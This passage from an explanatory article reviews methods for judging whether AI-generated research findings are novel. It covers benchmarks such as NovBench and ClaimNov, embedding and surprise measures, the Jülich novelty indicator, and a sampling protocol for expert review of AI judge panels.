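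On new pairs of hypotheses, a version trained only on biology picked the more novel one 69% of the time, and a version trained only on social science did so 64% of the time. A single model for all fields was right 62–63% of the time in each field. Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 percentage points over the strongest existing methods across novelty, feasibility and probability, but those methods scored each hypothesis separately. On novelty, the general model is only one or two points better than o4-mini Deep Research when that model compared the pairs directly. The general model's main advantage may be that it gives usable scores at all, without a web search.

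Versions of the model trained only on novelty ratings predicted the scientists' feasibility ratings no better than chance, and usually worse, so the training did not teach them to judge ideas in general. A developer could use such a model as one member of a panel, but would have to choose the score at which a finding counts as novel, because the training only teaches the model to rank ideas.

The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard. They all knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. They were also judging extensions of their own work, and tended to find a hypothesis less novel the more it resembled what they had proposed themselves. The ratings therefore partly measure how new an idea was to one scientist. A scientist who had privately considered an idea and dropped it could reasonably call it familiar even if nobody had published it.

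### What agreement can show when experts disagree

Bao and colleagues compare their trained models with human reviewers. Across 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. Several of the models exceed that rate. The comparison is rough because the reviewers judged different work by different criteria. Even on the same task, a model could exceed the rate at which experts agree with one another without being better than an expert.

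A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there is a consensus view on each pair, and each expert independently matches it with probability a. Two experts agree when both match the consensus or both miss it, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.61,

which gives a = 0.73. A model that always gave the consensus answer would match an individual expert 73% of the time. A model that scores 69% has thus passed the experts' agreement with one another and is still short of the best possible result. If experts agree only half the time, a is also one half, and no judge can do better than chance against them, however good it is.

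Disagreement among experts makes it harder to assess a judge's individual verdicts than its overall leaning. If many experts each reject half of a set of findings and a judge rejects almost none, the judge is more lenient than the experts, even if no two experts reject the same findings. RQ-Bench and the survey both found this kind of difference. An overall leaning also matters more for a vote than differences on individual findings, because judges that share a leaning outvote the one that doesn't. Measuring a judge's leaning takes a reasonable number of experts, because experts also differ in strictness. In the first round of RQ-Bench, one expert preferred GPT-5.5's question almost three times as often as the other.

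Reviewers sometimes disagree because they apply different standards and sometimes because they know different parts of the literature, but averaging their scores treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If two of three reviewers call a finding novel and the third names a paper that contains it, the third is right, but the average score would still be fairly high. A judge that matched the average perfectly would repeat the reviewers' mistakes, such as their failure to notice that a proposal about "resonance graphs" copied a 2023 paper. High agreement with experts is evidence that a judge could replace one of them on a panel, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct.

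### From ideas to completed findings

Most of these tests involve questions, proposals or untested hypotheses, but *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,684 completed papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, along with the reviewers' comments on each paper's novelty. Nineteen models each read the novelty claims from a paper's introduction, and each wrote its own assessment. A program then counted how many of the reviewers' points had a close match in the model's text.

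In NovBench, the best model covered only 27% of the reviewers' points, and GPT-4o covered at most 24%. Judges in RINoBench covered most of the reviewers' arguments. The two tests measure coverage differently. RINoBench used a language model to compare the arguments, while NovBench requires a fixed level of text similarity, which can miss a point expressed in other words. The models in NovBench also had less information, since they read only the authors' claims. One reviewer, for example, doubted the novelty of a study of language models' knowledge of physical objects, because newer models such as ChatGPT already had much more of that knowledge. A model in NovBench would have to supply such context from memory.

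Wu and colleagues also found that when a paper made several contributions, the models often discussed only some of them. GPT-4o made fewer negative comments and more neutral ones than the reviewers. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, made more negative comments than the reviewers, and some of its objections seemed forced. Its training had changed how critical it was without teaching it to criticize papers for the reasons experts would. Most of the papers in the set had been accepted, so the test provides little evidence of how the models judge work that reviewers found unoriginal.

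GPT-4o's leniency suggests that the leaning seen with ideas can also appear with finished work, though its size may be quite different. A finding includes a result, which may be novel even when the question is obvious. Judges and experts who see only the question cannot take the result into account, so a preference for broad questions over narrow ones may not carry over to findings.

Proofs and theorems differ even more from research questions, because an expert who says that a theorem is old can usually point to the earlier statement, and another expert can read it and agree. Taste should therefore cause less disagreement than in RQ-Bench, provided that experts are asked whether the result already exists and not whether it is interesting. But all the experts may have missed the same paper, which is a harder problem. A panel that agreed perfectly with Feng and colleagues' first count of novel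 Erdős solutions would have been wrong about four of the nine.

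## What can be checked besides the judges' opinion?

Experts can miss the same papers as the judges, so a developer should also test the panel on findings for which the right answer is certain. The simplest way is to take results from published papers, rewrite them in the style of the AI system's output, mix them with the real candidates, and count how many of the published results the panel calls novel.

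The number of planted findings that pass gives an estimate of f, the share of familiar findings that the panel as a whole passes. The estimate doesn't depend on the judges erring independently, because the count includes mistakes they all share. If 12 of 100 planted findings pass, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. If none pass, it could still be as high as 3%.

### Disguised papers

Planted findings should be about as hard to recognise as the old findings the system really produces, which are seldom word-for-word copies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 machine learning papers. The papers first appeared after March 2026, when the judges' training data had already ended, so no judge could know them from memory. Each paper received four disguises:

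1. the same content in the voice of a proposal;
2. a paraphrase;
3. a version with a different motivation, reordered contributions and no name for the method;
4. a version that starts from a different theory and replaces exact numbers with general statements.

At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguise could come from its source. Each of the 380 disguises went to the novelty checks with a list of papers containing the source and up to 19 earlier papers on related subjects.

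To also count wrongly rejected ideas, the team generated 3,000 ideas from recent papers and selected 400 that were missing from the closest earlier work but partly matched later publications. Claude Opus 4.6 did the matching, so these labels are less certain than the labels for the planted papers.

Among the seven existing checks in the study, those that rejected the most old work also rejected the most ideas that researchers later published. The team's check, ClaimNov, avoided this trade-off. It splits a proposal into one to four claims, finds the closest earlier claims for each, rates how fully they cover it, and passes the matches to a judge. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised pieces of old work (97%) and identified the right source for 366 of them. It rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas, while the judge without the matches rejected 11.8%.

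The team also inserted one contribution from an existing paper into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, while the best existing check passed 76. The same test can show whether a panel rejects a new finding because one part of it is old.

ClaimNov's success depends on having the source in a list of 20 papers. If it judged 1,000 candidates, 100 of them novel, with the same error rates, about 76% of its "novel" verdicts would be right. If a search found the decisive paper for only 70% of the familiar findings, and ClaimNov passed the rest as novel, that share would drop to 25%. Developers should test planted findings twice, once through the whole procedure, including the search, and once with the source supplied. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the error comes from the search.

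### Adding the source to the comparison set

Another test keeps the finding fixed and changes the comparison set. Let s(P, C) be the novelty score that a system gives a paper P relative to a set C of earlier papers. If someone adds a copy of P to the set, the score should fall:

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C).

In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) built tests from expected relations between novelty scores, which they call axioms. A paper's score should fall when the comparison set covers more of the paper, rise when the set becomes less relevant, and fall when the set moves later in time. The tests need no labels because each compares two scores for the same paper.

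They tested ten systems, usually on 100 papers from each of ten AI research topics. The table shows how often the scores from four of these systems moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

| Change to the comparison set | Distance to nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
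| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The nearest-paper measure uses only embeddings. It detects copies almost perfectly but does worse when claims are scattered across several papers, because no single paper becomes much closer. NovaScore has a language model compare individual claims, and RAG-Novelty gives a language model a summary of related work and then has it rate the paper. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist judge on only three topics and with an old model, GPT-4o mini, so a current model might do better.

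RAG-Novelty shows why such a test is useful even when human ratings are available. On the ICLR papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest for novelty, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the technical novelty scores, by far the best of any system. When Liu and Zhai gave it the retrieval summary for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. RAG-Novelty was apparently rating the quality of the abstract, which reviewers' novelty scores also reflect.

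The test needs a control, because in a pairwise tournament a paper's rank dropped about as much when Liu and Zhai added an unrelated paper as when they added a copy of it. OpenNovelty, a system that has to cite the earlier work behind its assessment, did much better. It pointed to the planted text for every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and over three quarters of the papers with scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms in 99 unaltered cases.

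To adapt this to a panel, a developer can take findings that the panel called novel, have a model write each one up as an earlier abstract, add that abstract to the list and have the panel vote again. Every judge should now answer "not novel". Adding an unrelated abstract of the same length should not change the votes. If a judge changes its vote on 80% of findings after the relevant addition and on 15% after the unrelated one, the content of the relevant abstract accounts for about 65 percentage points. The test works even for findings that really are new, because the list now includes an earlier abstract that reports them.

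Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because real earlier work often overlaps less neatly than a paraphrase does. In 197 cases where an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one, adding the named paper lowered the nearest-paper score only 25% of the time. The named paper typically ranked about eighth in similarity, so the nearest paper stayed the same.

### Distance from earlier work

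Embedding measures don't ask a model for a verdict at all. The obvious one is the average distance from a finding to its closest earlier papers, but papers lie closer together in some fields than in others, so the same distance can mean different things. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, correct for this with relative neighbour density (RND). For any text v, they compute its average distance to its Q nearest papers:

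ND(v) = [d(v, v₁) + … + d(v, v_Q)] / Q,

where d is the cosine distance between embeddings, which depends on the angle between them. A high ND means that v lies in a sparse region. The program computes ND for the idea and for each of its P nearest neighbours, and the score is

RND = 100 × (number of neighbours whose ND is no higher than the idea's) / P.

The team used P = 100 and Q = 50. If an idea's average distance is 0.30 and 83 of its 100 neighbours have an average of 0.30 or less, its score is 83.

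The evaluation used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to five nearest abstracts | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten retrieved papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

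The labels make these results hard to interpret. The "novel" papers all date from 2024 or 2025, and the "non-novel" ones are older, highly cited papers from the same conference or journal, so a program that read only the publication date would score a perfect 1.0. Most of the older papers were original when they appeared, and many became highly cited because others built on them. RND may therefore detect how much similar work has accumulated around a paper rather than whether its idea was new when it was published. In the mixed set, the novel papers are all medical and the others are about machine learning, so a program that recognised only the field would also get a perfect score.

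On Liu and Zhai's tests, RND responded correctly to 99% of exact copies and 97% of paraphrases, but to only 53% of papers with a quarter of their claims scattered over other work. Its scores barely correlated with the ICLR reviewers' novelty scores. A very small distance is therefore a reliable warning that a finding may be a copy, and measuring it takes little compute. Unusual jargon or nonsense can also place a text far from everything else, so a large distance is weak evidence of novelty.

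### Surprise

A system that analyses data can also measure surprise, meaning how much a result changes a model's beliefs. AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) receives a dataset, proposes hypotheses, and writes and runs code to test them. It uses surprise to decide which line of inquiry to continue.

To measure surprise, the program asks a model n times whether a hypothesis is true, before showing it any results, and counts the "true" answers, k₀. It then adds the results to the prompt, asks n more times and counts again, k₁. Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability, represent the two states of belief:

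before: Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)

after: Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + 2n − k₀ − k₁).

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). The result counts as surprising if the mean crosses 0.5. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

One invented hypothesis is that workers with longer commutes are more satisfied with their jobs. The model outputs "true" in two of ten calls, which gives Beta(3, 9) with a mean of 0.25. The program then analyses a survey, and the pattern holds. With these results in the prompt, the model outputs "true" in nine of ten calls. The new distribution is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.55, so the finding is surprising, with a divergence of about 2.4. If only seven of the later outputs had been "true", the mean would have been 0.45 and the surprise would have been zero.

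Suppose the researchers who collected the survey published the same pattern ten years ago. The calculation doesn't change, because it doesn't include a literature search. The model either wasn't trained on their paper or failed to recall it. This could easily happen in AutoDiscovery's own tests, since some of the 21 datasets come from a benchmark that its developers assembled from published papers. Conversely, a result that everyone expected but nobody had tested would be new but unsurprising.

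A model's surprise seems to correspond to human surprise. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the discoveries that surprised the model also surprised experts in the field. But the experts were reporting their own expectations, and a published result can also surprise an expert, so their surprise doesn't establish that a finding is new.

The original method also counts too many surprises, because it doesn't account for what the system has already found. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the most similar earlier findings from the same run before asking for its initial belief. The number of surprises fell by 37.5%. Human experts also judged that earlier discoveries largely implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. A good literature search might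 remove more surprises than the system's own earlier findings did. Surprise is therefore better for choosing which findings to look up first than for deciding whether they are new.

### The Jülich indicator

The largest test of automated novelty scores so far was a competition. The UK Metascience Unit, a public body that studies how research works, launched the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge in September 2025. Thirty teams built programs to predict how novel experts would find a paper, and a team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won in June 2026. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, describes how its indicator works:

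1. A language model reads the study and a selection of the works it cites.
2. From these it works out what researchers in the field knew when the study appeared and which questions were still open.
3. It identifies what the study adds, such as an original method, a surprising result or the solution to an unsolved problem.
4. It collects arguments for and against the study's novelty and weighs them.
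5. It gives a score from 0 to 100, an interval that expresses its confidence, and a written justification.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of prompts like CreativeMath's, which list only reasons to answer "novel".

For the test, the organisers drew a random sample of recent papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and gave the full texts to experts in each field. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot …* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 papers. The teams never saw the ratings, so they could not tune their programs to them, and the evaluators did not know which team had submitted which entry. However, there was only about one expert per paper, so unless many experts rated several papers, most papers had a single rating, which is a noisy standard for any one of them.

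The published accounts rank the entries but give no correlation or error rate to show how well the winner agreed with the experts. Anajama reports that the Jülich indicator came closest to the experts' ratings, and Demes reports that it came top on most of the criteria. The team's press release, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), claims the best results on all of the criteria. Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, told Anajama that a program can detect the experts' consensus "more reliably than a given human can". A program could meet that standard and still often misjudge the consensus, because a single expert is often a poor guide to it.

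The organisers validated the indicator only on journal articles. The model uses an article's references to look for earlier work, but an AI-generated finding may have no references. If it has some, they may be limited to papers available to the generating model, which may not include the one that settles whether the finding is new. The Jülich team also defines novelty by a study's contribution to scientific progress, so its score partly measures importance.

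The interval could still be useful to a panel. If "novel" requires a score of at least 60, a person should review a finding with a score of 65 and an interval from 50 to 80, while one with an interval from 70 to 85 might not need review. The developer would first have to check on rated papers that the intervals contain the experts' scores as often as they should.

### Which findings should experts see?

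Steyn argues that value judgments about research quality should remain "human-driven", according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). People can't check everything, so evaluators may be tempted to send them only the cases where the judges disagree.

Carlos Arleo's entry in the same competition shows how a panel of AI judges can give a fabricated paper a good score. It has five to ten judges score a paper, and strong disagreement triggers a second panel. *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?* describes a test on a fabricated paper with invented units, misapplied physics and no data. The system scored it 0.70, "Moderately Novel". According to Arleo, the paper satisfied all the judges at once, so a rule that looks for disagreement could not catch it. The score may have been defensible as a verdict on novelty alone,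 but a reader would take it as praise. When Arleo added a separate screen for evidence and testability, the score fell to 0.40.

Experts should therefore see a random sample of the unanimous votes as well as the split ones. In the three-judge example with shared errors, the panel votes on 1,000 candidates, 100 of them novel, though the developer doesn't know that. An expert needs ten minutes per finding.

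| Votes for "novel" | Findings | Actually novel | Experts check | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 186 | 63 | a random 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 125 | 23 | all | 21 |
| 1 | 244 | 6 | all | 41 |
| 0 | 445 | 8 | a random 60 | 10 |

The protocol has five steps.

1. Before anyone looks at the votes, the developer fixes the threshold and the sample sizes and adds some planted old findings to the candidates.
2. The panel votes, and a program sorts the findings by the number of "novel" votes.
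3. Experts receive the split votes and the samples in random order, without the votes. They look for an earlier source and name it if they find one. A few planted findings in their pile show how often they miss a source.
4. The developer estimates the number of novel findings in each group. If 20 of the 60 sampled 3–0 votes turn out to be novel, the group of 186 contains about 62. One novel finding among the 60 sampled 0–3 votes suggests about seven in that group. With the 29 that the experts find among the split votes, the estimate is 98, close to the true 100.
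5. The developer decides what to do with the unanimous votes that nobody has checked.

In this example, someone who assumed the judges were independent would expect 68% of the unanimous "novel" verdicts to be right, but the experts confirm only a third of those in the sample. The plausible range is about 23% to 46%, which rules out 68%. Checking the other 126 unanimous "novel" verdicts would take another 21 hours and would be worth it, since about 43 of them are novel. The sample of findings with 0–3 votes gives a less precise estimate, because one novel finding in 60 is compatible with anything from one or two missed findings in the whole group to almost 40.

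The whole procedure takes about 103 hours, compared with 167 for checking all 1,000 findings. Experts spend the most time on the group with one "novel" vote, where they take 41 hours to find six novel results. After one round, a developer might sample that group too, saving about 31 hours. A better panel would save more time, but the developer would have to check a sample to show that it is better.

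### What to report

A reader can interpret a panel's verdicts only with enough detail to repeat the vote or recount it. A study should report:

- **The models**, with exact versions and settings, the number of calls to each, and any relation to the system that produced the findings.
- **The prompts**, in full, since one sentence changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by 53 points in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues.
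- **The comparison set**, including the search engine, the queries and the number of papers that each judge saw.
- **The search date**, because a search cannot find what nobody had published or indexed by then.
- **The threshold**, with the rules for ties, unclear answers and missing votes.
- **The vote splits**, so that readers can apply another threshold.
- **The tests**, meaning the pass rate for planted findings, the effect of adding the source, and what the experts found in each group.

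*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system that proposes scientific laws from retrieved papers. The paper claims only "qualified novelty" for these laws, meaning that they are novel relative to the retrieved papers. A panel's result can be reported the same way: "A majority of three models classified 311 of 1,000 findings as novel, 186 of them unanimously, relative to 20 abstracts per finding that we retrieved from Semantic Scholar on 1 December 2026."
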